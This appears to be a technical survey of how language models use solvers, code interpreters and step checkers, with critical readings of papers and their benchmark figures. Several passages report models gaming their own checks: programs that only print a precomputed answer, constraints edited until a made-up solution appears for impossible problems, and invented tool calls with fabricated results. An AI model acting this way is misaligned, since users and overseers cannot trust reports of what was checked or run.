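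The latest models gain little from a solver on small logic problems but still gain a good deal on large ones. On practical scheduling problems, translation may lower their accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues compared translating problems for a solver with having the model solve them directly, using calendar, trip and meeting planning as well as ZebraLogic. Their models included GPT-5, o3-mini and two other reasoning models, which write long traces before answering. Solving the problem directly was more accurate in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

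Most of the translation errors examined were wrong constraints, some as simple as a meeting time written as 9:16 instead of 9:18. Translation also became less reliable on larger problems. For the Python versions, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was usually less than half the accuracy on the 20% with the fewest.

Reasoning models also don't always leave the work to the solver. Amonkar and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often tried to solve the problem when it was supposed to translate it. Sometimes it wrote a program that only printed an answer it had already worked out, so running the program checked nothing. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) points out that this extra reasoning duplicates the solver's work and increases on hard problems, the ones a solver is meant to take over.

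Translation can also be reliable for most kinds of problem and fail on one. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested the open model Gemma 4 31B on 77 constraint problems of seven kinds. Chain of thought got 98.7% of them right, while translating them for a solver got 84.4% right without retries and 89.6% with retries and the most detailed feedback. The solver scored 100% on six of the seven kinds. On the seventh, duty rosters, the translation has to count workers per day and shifts per worker, and the solver scored 0% without retries and 33.3% with them.

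Sarkar also found that retries can do harm when a problem has no solution. When a weaker model was told only that the solver had found no solution, it kept editing the constraints until one appeared, and so returned made-up answers to 79% of the impossible problems. The share fell to 7% when the model was told which constraints conflicted and that the problem might be impossible.

The strongest evidence for solvers comes from larger puzzles. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models write answer set programs, which can express rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". The model then read the solver's output and either accepted it or rewrote the program. The table gives percentage accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

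| Problems | Alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest ZebraLogic puzzles | 74.7 | 96.7 |
| Logic grids from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 | 32.3 | 97.7 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 10.3 | 74.7 |
| Block-stacking plans with disguised wording | 83.7 | 98.3 |

On the 12 × 12 grids, Gemini solved all 20 puzzles with the solver and none without it, using about 25,000 tokens per puzzle either way. Without the solver, the reasoning models wrote less on the largest grids than on the 8 × 8 ones.

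Much of the improvement from using a solver depends on letting the model revise its program. Averaged over five models and all the tasks, accuracy was 51.3% without a solver, 54.6% with one attempt at a program and 78.0% with revisions. Amonkar and colleagues allowed a revision only when the code failed or found no plan, while Ishay and Lee's models could reject any result that looked wrong. That difference, along with the larger puzzles, may explain why the two experiments had opposite results. Even so, 5% of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37% of those that DeepSeek-V3 accepted.

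The solver gave no overall gain on BoardgameQA, where rules conflict but the text states which one takes priority. The choice of formal language also matters, and a later section covers choosing a solver for each problem.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on combinatorial problems such as colouring graphs and placing chess queens. The models could use Python with SAT and SMT solvers. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with these tools.

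| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 → 91.7 | 66.9 → 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 → 90.2 | 42.6 → 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 → 91.4 | 51.7 → 72.9 |

The gains were 4 to 7 points on the easier set and 14 to 35 on the harder one. The harder set includes only problems that at least one leading model had failed, which probably makes the tools look more useful than they would on an unfiltered set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with tools, falling from 82.7% to 71.8% on the easier problems. The models could call the tools up to eight times per problem and reason between calls, so the gains don't come only from translating the whole problem once.

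## Calling code and solvers in the middle of reasoning

A model that repeatedly calls a tool while working on a problem writes some reasoning, then a short program, reads the output and continues from there. Unlike a model that only translates the problem for a solver, it still has to write the reasoning before and after each output.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give an example from a competition. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model first worked out in words that this equation must have a solution x between 0 and 1, other than 1/2:

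m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model could not solve this problem by algebra, so it wrote a program that tried all 10,000 pairs and looked for places where the left side crosses π. The program returned 940, which is correct.

The argument still has a gap. The program splits the range at 1/2 and compares only the two ends of each half, so it would miss an equation with two solutions in the same half. No pair here causes that problem, but the model didn't show this. Its reasoning also doesn't explain why the answer is 940. The polygon exists exactly when one of the numbers is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, which gives 2 × 5 × 94 pairs.

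### Learning when to call

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. At each turn, the model has the problem and the history of everything written so far, and it adds either text or code. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, executes the code and adds the output or error message to the history. Variables stay in the sandbox between calls, so the model can define a function once and reuse it. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or runs out of turns.

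Offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 66.0% without tools and 58.0% when the prompt offered Python. It made almost no calls to Python, so the offer alone seems to have disrupted its reasoning.

When such a model does call the tool, the call may come too late to help. In one counting problem, the method required a whole-number average, but the model's calculation in words gave 2420/32, or 75.625. The model then called the tool once, with its faulty assumptions written into the code. The program rounded the result down to 75, which hid the error. A trained version of the model used code for the intermediate steps and got the right answer, 88.

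Cheng and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, it imitated traces from GPT-OSS-120B, which makes many short calls, on problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with tools than without. They also mixed in traces without tools. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, training on tool traces alone had cut accuracy without tools from 54.3% to 34.1%, because the model kept writing programs and making up their outputs. With the mixture, accuracy without tools was 49.0%.

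The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and the reward depends only on the final answer. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026), a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight attempts are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.

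Training makes everything the model wrote in the two right attempts more likely, including its calls to the interpreter, so no separate reward for calling is needed. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training problems therefore have to be hard enough that attempts with code succeed more often than attempts without it. Cheng and colleagues used olympiad-level problems.

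The table shows percentage accuracy for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Before training, no tools | After training, no tools | After training, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The middle column separates the effect of the training from that of the tool. On BeyondAIME, training added about 5 points and Python another 11.5. With Python, the model also beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 76.8% without tools.

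It is less clear that calling code early helps in itself. Lin and Xu tried to train Qwen3-8B to call sooner by adding a bonus for early code to the reward, but training collapsed. The training method computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward. When every attempt in a group is right, this cancels the reward for being right and leaves only differences in the bonus, so about half the right answers are treated as bad. Lin and Xu then added a small, bounded adjustment directly to the advantage instead. The first call moved from around the 4,000th token to around the 1,000th, and calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change.

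Payoungkhamdee and colleagues looked for behaviors that distinguish models that use an interpreter well. Of three models they tested on symbolic puzzles, Qwen3-8B was the most accurate, at 66.5%, while the other two scored 36.2% and 10.3%. Qwen3-8B revised a failed attempt in 44% of its responses, and the other two did so in under 10%. It also checked results and worked backward from the goal more often.

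Comparing three models isn't enough to show that these habits improve accuracy, so the researchers tried teaching the habits to models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the training traces to include the habits, then trained three models on either the original or the rewritten traces before reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Untrained | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
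|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. The rewritten traces helped the two weaker models slightly and made Qwen3-8B considerably worse, perhaps because they displaced useful behaviors it already had.

### Why a tool widens the range of solvable problems

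Lin and Xu also give two proofs that tools let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. In the first, the solution requires the output of a function that returns a fixed but random string of m bits for each input. A model with the tool can call the function, while a model without it has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is negligible for a long string. The proof is valid, but it relies on a function that no amount of reasoning can predict, and most mathematics isn't like that.

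The second proof concerns length and is closer to practice. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, whereas a model that checks them in words needs at least one step for each. For any token limit, some problem is large enough that reasoning through it in words would exceed the limit, while a program to solve it would still fit. This shows that a model can't use certain methods without a tool, but not that it can't reach the answers another way. For example, a model that knows the formula for the sum of the first ten million numbers doesn't need a loop.

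Both proofs assume that a model with a tool can always ignore it and do as well as it would without it. The drop on BeyondAIME when Cheng and colleagues offered Python suggests that real models don't always do this.

Lin and Xu tested the theory on the 512 hardest suitable problems in the Omni-MATH collection, with 256 attempts at each. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to use Python solved 82.0% of them at least once, compared with 68.4% for the ordinary model without tools. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the ordinary model. The model with Python was about 9 percentage points ahead even on problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as poorly suited to computation.

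Only the model that used the tool had extra training, which could also explain part of the gap. But Lin and Xu cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning without tools improved first attempts without increasing the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. The tool therefore probably caused much of the gap.

A tool also helps with problems that would easily fit within the token limit, because models lose track. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles in which they had to put a list in order by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of those whose shortest solution took 10 swaps, 34% at 30 swaps and under 10% beyond 50. A simple formula fits these results: the chance of completing d steps without error is at most about

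exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The first term is a constant 2% risk of error per step. The second raises that risk by 0.1 percentage points with every step, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the model's attention spreading over a longer trace. The chance of having made no error falls to one half at about 22 steps. For the twelve models they tested, it reached one half at between 19 and 31 steps.

On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored 17% to 42% when they reasoned in words and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver. The remaining errors came from formatting calls badly and copying the result incorrectly. Since this solver finds the whole solution, Guo and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on what a tool can add.

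They also argue that training can't remove the problem, because training on 5,000 ideal traces raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. But that experiment used only one 8-billion-parameter model, which is weak evidence for a limit on all models of this type.

### SymCode: a solution written as one program

In *SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025), the model writes one Python script that uses SymPy and puts its reasoning in the comments. It has to declare what each symbol can be, such as a positive whole number, and substitute its solutions back into the original equations. It should also include assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. In the SymCode+ version, the script goes back to the model after an error or failed assertion, for up to two or three corrections.

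This is close to translating the whole problem, but the script can contain intermediate steps with explanations that a person can follow. The table compares percentage accuracy with that of the best of three methods that reason in words.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Best in words | 93.4 | 68.0 | 51.7 |
| | SymCode+ | 91.4 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
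| Llama 3.2 90B | Best in words | 64.4 | 36.8 | 23.3 |
| | SymCode+ | 68.8 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Best in words | 88.4 | 24.8 | 11.6 |
| | SymCode+ | 93.2 | 38.4 | 21.6 |

The gains are mostly on the harder problems, but the test sets are small. GPT-5-nano's 13-point gain on AIME is eight problems out of 60. The OlympiadBench scores are all multiples of 0.8%, which fits a test of 125 problems better than the 674 the paper describes. GPT-OSS-20B also did far worse in the SymCode experiment than in Cheng and colleagues' test, where it scored 86.7% on AIME 2025 with tools and a generous token limit, so something in the SymCode setup probably held it back.

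SymPy seems to contribute most to SymCode's accuracy. Without the correction loop, GPT-5-nano's AIME score fell from 65.0% to 61.7%. Removing the assertions as well lowered it to 58.5%, and replacing SymPy with ordinary numerical code lowered it to 48.3%. SymCode's scripts averaged 699 tokens, or 890 with corrections, compared with 2,991 for chain of thought.

The kinds of mistakes GPT-5-nano made on AIME also differed. With the best method that reasoned in words, 41.4% of its errors were arithmetic slips and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misreading the problem and 31.3% from using the software library incorrectly. Incorrect library use often causes a visible error, but a script based on a misread problem can run without one, because its assertions test the solution against the model's interpretation of the problem.

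### When code replaces the argument

In the polygon example, the answer was right but the argument was incomplete. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia, where the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. The term covers checking many cases and then treating the pattern as proved, but not using code for a hard calculation.

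One of their examples is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with algebra, then used a program to try all 15 pairings for each starting value up to some bound. The program found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

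They are, but a search up to a bound can't prove it. If the set starts at n, the smallest possible sum of two products is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the largest possible third product is (n + 4)(n + 5). The sum is larger whenever n is above 6, so only six starting values need checking. Adding this short argument to the program's output would have completed a proof.

To measure how common this is, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues assembled PYMATH, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 classified Python as helpful but not sufficient. Two team members checked a sample of 40 problems, and both agreed with 76.2% of those GPT-5 had put in this category. The team then tested seven models on 1,000 of the PYMATH problems, with and without a code interpreter.

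The comparison of written reasoning covered only cases where the final answer was right. GPT-5 read the two solutions in random order, scored each for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and picked the one with the lower average score. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. The table shows percentages, with arrows pointing from the result without code to the result with code.

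| Model | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Comparisons won with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 |
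| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 |

The paper's headline result is that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often than models with them. That figure is the relative difference for GPT-4.1-mini, which won 58.6% of comparisons without code and 41.4% with it. Averaged over the seven models, the versions without code won 52.4% of comparisons and those with code won 47.6%.

The headline figures also come from different models. o4-mini had the largest accuracy gain, 19.3 points, and Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5. Only these two models' solutions with code won more than half the comparisons. The other five gained at most 4.4 points, and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3. For most of the models, code changed accuracy little and made the written solution somewhat worse. The table therefore doesn't show large accuracy gains accompanied by worse arguments.

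The other measures support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Even without tools, solutions lacked nearly half the reference steps, so the count of missing steps must partly reflect valid solutions that take another route. A process reward model gave lower scores to solutions with code for six of the seven models. But it also gave GPT-5 the lowest scores without tools, although GPT-5 solved the most problems. For Claude Opus 4, the measures disagree. The reward model's score fell from 77.9% to 57.8% with code, while GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the solutions with code.

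Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the solutions by number of tool calls. For most models, the more calls the version with tools made, the more often the version without tools won. The researchers interpret this as damage from relying on the tool, but hard problems probably require more calls and are also harder to argue properly, which could produce the same trend. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit their interpretation well, since it used code on 99.8% of the problems and did best in the comparisons.

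When the models used code, arithmetic and algebra errors became less common, but errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all the models. Fewer solutions were free of errors. The shift in the kinds of error is plausible and resembles the one in SymCode, where the interpreter removed slips but left mistakes in setting up the problem. However, GPT-5 again graded the solutions, including its own.

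Two authors checked the reasoning by hand in only 70 solutions, ten per model, chosen because they looked suspicious on every measure. They found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary solutions. It also means nearly half of the most suspicious cases were false alarms.

The proposed remedy is preference training. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a solution under instructions to treat code results as hints and derive the answer mathematically. It then rewrote part of that solution to rely on the tool's output. Training taught the model to prefer the first version. Both versions had the same results, so the model couldn't improve its score just by learning which answers were right.

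| GPT-4.1 with code | Right answers | Reference steps missing | Comparisons won against the original | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| With the instruction only | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| After preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

Preference training made the solutions more complete and more convincing to GPT-5 without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points (six problems), and the reward model's score fell. Nobody has shown that human readers would find the new arguments sounder, or that the method works on a model other than GPT-4.1.

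### Calls to tools that don't exist

Training a model to reason before it acts may also make it more likely to invent a tool. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests that require a particular tool, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. In one task the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one. Each task has 296 requests, and the right response to each is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A language model judged whether the tested model had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

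The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B did so before and after reinforcement learning on tool use. "Task reward" measures how well it used tools that were available.

| Training | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning, then calling | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning itself. The two training runs differed only in that step. But the model trained with reasoning also learned the task much better, so its higher rate could reflect a stronger habit of calling tools, regardless of how it acquired that habit.

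That explanation doesn't fully account for the results of two other experiments. In one, reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics without tools also raised the rate. The other tested Qwen3-8B with its optional "thinking" mode off and on. Turning it on raised the rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when an irrelevant tool was present, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when there were no tools, a difference of about four requests out of 296. The dramatic figures therefore depend heavily on the model.

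These tests covered single requests for missing tools and did not include a code interpreter. In a working loop, separate software runs the code and returns the output, so a call to a missing tool should fail. The risk is greater when the model can write both the call and a made-up result, and the user can't tell that nothing ran.

Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have barely helped. With no tools available, it still did so 87.5% of the time, down from 90.2%. Preference training on honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8%, still well above the original model's 34.8%, and reduced the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34.

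## Checking each step before the next is written

A model with a code interpreter chooses when to call it, so any reasoning it doesn't submit to the interpreter goes unchecked. Step-by-step checking removes that choice by testing every step.

### How LogicTrack scores a step

In LogicTrack, Hu and colleagues' system, the model must write each step in three parts. The context lists the premises and earlier conclusions the step uses, the explanation states any assumptions missing from the question, and the conclusion is the new claim. In the puzzle about the doctor, the context would be "the doctor drinks coffee" and "Adam drinks tea", the explanation would be that coffee and tea are different drinks, and the conclusion would be that Adam is not the doctor.

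GPT-4o-mini translates all this into SMT-LIB, and Z3 runs the refutation test. Because Z3 receives only the premises that the step cites, a true conclusion can fail the test if the model cites the wrong ones.

VeriCoT looks for missing premises after the model has written a step, whereas LogicTrack makes the model state them as part of the step. LogicTrack's prompt allows only links between word meanings, such as "a father is a parent", and forbids assumptions that fill a logical gap. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the explanation conflicts with the question, with instructions to be lenient. One of the examples of a conflict in its prompt is doubtful, because the remark labelled as a conflict is true. The context is that a dog is round and a cat is green, and the remark is that we don't know if the cat is round.

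Each step gets a score:

score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the assumptions come from the question or are acceptable common sense, and can all be true together, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if Z3 confirms the step, 0 if Z3 refutes the step or the translation never becomes valid code, and a constant α between 0 and 1 if Z3 can neither confirm nor refute the step. The weight λ sets how much fidelity and verification each count.

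LogicTrack accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the average for the trace so far is at least 0.5. With equal weights, the step about Adam and the doctor scores 1. The unsupported claim that Adam is the nurse scores 0.5 + 0.5α, so it would pass if α were 0.6 or more. Hu and colleagues give partial credit because Z3 may fail to settle a correct step, but an unsupported step gets the same credit.

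When a step fails its check, the model receives the accepted steps and a short report of what went wrong, then rewrites the trace from the failed step. It can do this at most twice per step.

### More confirmed steps, slightly more right answers

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight datasets, with about 1,255 questions in all, judging by the percentages. The table shows each model's results in percent, without and with LogicTrack.

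| Model | Answer accuracy | Verified correct rate | Unverified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 → 78.5 | 21.5 → 46.6 | 37.3 → 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 → 70.6 | 16.3 → 35.5 | 47.4 → 30.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6 → 52.8 | 18.4 → 29.8 | 37.9 → 24.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5 → 70.4 | 26.1 → 39.7 | 38.3 → 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 → 56.8 | 9.2 → 32.8 | 41.7 → 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.0 → 75.1 | 23.8 → 41.4 | 42.1 → 26.9 |
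| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0 → 81.1 | 19.4 → 27.3 | 62.7 → 54.8 |

Overall accuracy rose for all seven models, but by less than 2 points for four of them. Across the 56 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy rose in 29 and fell in 18. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, with about 98 more correct answers. About half of those were on ProofWriter, where its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%, but its accuracy on LogiQA fell from 61.9% to 54.6%.

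GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 86.1% to 100%, a gain that is hard to believe. Xu and colleagues measured 80.0% for the larger GPT-4o and 72.3% for o4-mini on their own sample of e-SNLI.

The share of unverified steps fell much more consistently, in 52 of the 56 combinations. For Gemini on FOLIO, it fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. The share rose in three combinations, all with Gemini, including from 55.0% to 68.4% on the SARA tax questions.

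That measure favours LogicTrack, because LogicTrack selects steps using the same kind of check that produces the score. Suppose a useless checker rejected 42% of steps at random, about Llama's share of unverified steps without LogicTrack. Retrying each rejected step once would cut the share to about 18% (0.42²) without improving the reasoning. Llama's actual share with LogicTrack was 18.7%. Some of the rewritten steps are surely improvements, but the fall in unverified steps doesn't show how many. Answer accuracy is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the checker.

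Hu and colleagues also tried each half of the score separately on SARA. The table gives answer accuracy, then the share of unverified steps, in percent.

| Score used | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No LogicTrack | 60.3 / 32.6 | 52.9 / 39.1 |
| Fidelity only | 71.0 / 37.2 | 64.0 / 48.8 |
| Verification only | 73.2 / 15.8 | 62.5 / 7.9 |
| Both | 73.2 / 10.8 | 63.6 / 9.9 |

The fidelity check alone, which relies heavily on a language model's judgment, produced most or all of the accuracy gain. Adding Z3's entailment test gave GPT-4o-mini about six more right answers out of 272 and Llama one fewer. However, the entailment test made far more steps verifiable, which helps anyone rechecking the trace.

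### Is checking during better than checking after?

Hu and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing LogicTrack with LogicReward, for which Xu and colleagues used Isabelle's checks of finished traces to choose training data. Both systems used Llama 3.1 8B. LogicTrack averaged 57.7% across the eight datasets and LogicReward 43.4%. Llama fine-tuned on LogicTrack's traces scored 68.1%.

The 14-point gap between LogicTrack and LogicReward is very weak evidence about when to check. Ordinary Llama, without either system, averages 57.5% on the same datasets. LogicTrack scored about the same, so the gap exists because LogicReward did far worse than the model it started from. Xu and colleagues had found that LogicReward did better than that model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the six datasets that both papers used.

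| Dataset | Untrained Llama (Hu) | LogicTrack (Hu) | LogicReward (Hu) | LogicReward (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 48.3 | 45.7 | 31.0 | 57.1 |
| e-SNLI | 22.5 | 21.7 | 1.6 | 62.1 |
| LogiQA | 46.0 | 50.0 | 39.2 | 56.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 85.0 | 87.0 | 61.0 | 90.3 |
| ProofWriter | 59.8 | 57.3 | 41.2 | 48.4 |
| QASC | 84.9 | 75.3 | 60.3 | 97.8 |

The fall from 62.1% to 1.6% is too large to be explained by the two papers' different test questions, since random guessing on e-SNLI, which has three possible labels, would give about 33%. The most likely cause is a difference in formatting. LogicReward had trained its model on one layout, but Hu and colleagues prompted it for steps in LogicTrack's three-part form. They then used fixed text patterns to find the answer and counted any response that didn't match as unanswered.

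Even without that problem, the comparison would not isolate the effect of when the check runs, because LogicTrack can use a solver and a second language model while it answers, whereas LogicReward's model answers without either. A fair test would keep the model, the translator and the number of rewrites the same, and change only when the check runs.

The 68.1% is an average over questions, while the other two figures are averages over datasets. Averaged over datasets, the fine-tuned model scores 70.9%. Its training examples came mostly from the benchmarks it was tested on, and Hu and colleagues kept only traces with right answers, so the model may have learned the expected format as well as better reasoning. SARA is a better test because none of the training examples came from it. On SARA, fine-tuning raised Llama from 52.9% to 63.2% and Qwen2.5-7B from 62.5% to 63.6%, but lowered Mistral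 from 59.9% to 51.8%.

The training also taught the models to discard a step and try again without a solver, by writing a special marker. Their steps didn't become easier to verify. The unverified share, calculated from the results for each dataset, rose after training from 41.7% to 44.5% for Llama and from 37.9% to 47.0% for Mistral. Hu and colleagues report that step quality improved, but their measure counts only traces with right answers, so it rises when accuracy does.

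In one published example, the fine-tuned Qwen has to determine whether Sally, a yumpus, is bitter. It first concludes that she is not opaque, then discards that step and follows the chain of rules that leads to "not bitter". The discarded step was valid, because it follows from the premise that no yumpus is opaque, but it didn't help to settle whether Sally is bitter. Saparov and He found that valid but unhelpful steps like this one caused most failed proofs.

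### SymStep: suggesting what to solve next

In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to guide the direction of the model's reasoning as well as catch its errors. The model makes one small claim per turn, such as "DEDUCE: Bob, color, Blue". A text pattern can parse this format, so no language model has to translate the claim.

The checker is a constraint propagator, a program that keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have one red, one blue and one green house between them. When the model writes that Bob's house is blue, the propagator crosses blue off for Alice and Carol. If the model then writes that Carol's is green, only red is left for Alice, so the propagator fills it in. It rejects a claim that uses a crossed-off value or leaves someone with no possible value. According to the paper, the propagator fills in about 60% of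 the assignments by elimination, which makes SymStep partly a solver.

This checks whether a claim is consistent with the claims already accepted, not whether the clues entail it. As the paper describes it, the grid starts with every value possible, and the propagator uses only the accepted claims and the rule that no two people share a value. Suppose the clues give Alice the cat, but the model's first claim is that Carol has it. The propagator would accept the claim and cross the cat off for Alice, so the error would spread.

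A second version, SymStep+G, adds a hint after each accepted claim. The hint lists the possible values for the undecided entry that has the fewest, for example "Blake's drink must be one of: {Coffee, Juice}". Usmanova and colleagues tested both versions with Claude Haiku on 14 puzzles of their own and 35 of the 1,000 in ZebraLogic.

| Method | Own puzzles solved | ZebraLogic puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
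| Answer only | 2 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Chain of thought | 0 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Self-refinement | 5 of 14 | – |
| Logic-LM | 0 of 14 | – |
| SymStep | 12 of 14 | 28 of 35 |
| SymStep+G | 14 of 14 | 34 of 35 |

The zeros are suspicious because the 35 ZebraLogic puzzles have only two or three houses, and He and Wang's models did far better on puzzles that small, both when reasoning in words and when using a solver. Self-refinement also solved four of the five hard puzzles in the authors' set but none of the four easy ones.

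Errors in extracting the answers could explain this result. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their extraction program worked for Haiku's short replies but missed the answers in Sonnet's longer ones, so Sonnet's baselines also scored 0%. Chain of thought makes Haiku's replies longer too. The problem doesn't affect SymStep because its answer comes directly from the grid.

Some of the failures could still be real. In the paper's example, the model's reasoning concludes that Adam is the engineer, but its final answer lists him as the teacher. A grid that keeps every accepted claim would prevent that mistake.

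The most interesting result comes from an experiment on six puzzles, each run three times:

| Feedback to the model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None (chain of thought) | 0% |
| Contradictions only | 72% |
| Hints only | 100% |
| Contradictions and hints | 100% |

When the model got only reports of contradictions, it rarely contradicted itself but often repeated itself without making progress. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was choosing what to work out next. That fits Saparov and He's finding, but the difference between 72% and 100% is five runs out of 18. The model still had a checker in the "hints only" runs. The propagator updated the grid after each claim and used it to write the hints, but didn't report contradictions.

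Some hints reveal the answer. In the published transcript, after the model places Bob in the blue house and Carol in the green one, the next hint lists only red for Alice. After the model repeats that, the hint for Alice's pet lists only the cat. One clue in the puzzle is that the person in the red house has a cat, but the propagator described in the paper has no access to the clues. Unless the shortened transcript leaves out other claims, the propagator had more information than the description suggests, and the model was partly copying the solution.

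Hints also don't always help. On six scheduling puzzles, SymStep solved five without them and four with them. Usmanova and colleagues suggest that the hints interrupted the natural order of two of the puzzles. On 35 algebra questions, SymStep without hints got 66% right and chain of thought got 89%, so the one-claim format itself can lower accuracy.

A solver can also help encourage progress during training. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a method that rewards a step only if an SMT solver finds it valid and the earlier steps don't already imply it. The best gain on ZebraLogic was 49.7 points over the untrained model, and the best gain over training that rewarded only the final answer was 15.4 points. The rule discourages repetition, but the step about Sally not being opaque would still earn the reward because it is new and valid.

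### Checking while the model keeps writing

LogicTrack and SymStep both impose a format on the model's reasoning and pause after every step until it has been checked. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues' *interwhen* (2026) lets the model reason freely and runs the checks alongside, without pausing after each step.

At natural breaks, such as a new paragraph or the words "But wait", the system starts a copy of the model and asks it to extract the facts that the checkers need, such as the moves so far in a maze problem. Small programs then test those facts against the rules and return true, false or unknown. If nothing is false, the original model doesn't have to pause. If a rule is broken, the system deletes everything written since the break, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there. After five corrections, it stops and returns "No solution".

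Deleting text can't undo an action in the outside world, such as changing a customer's account, so the system holds back these actions until the check finishes.

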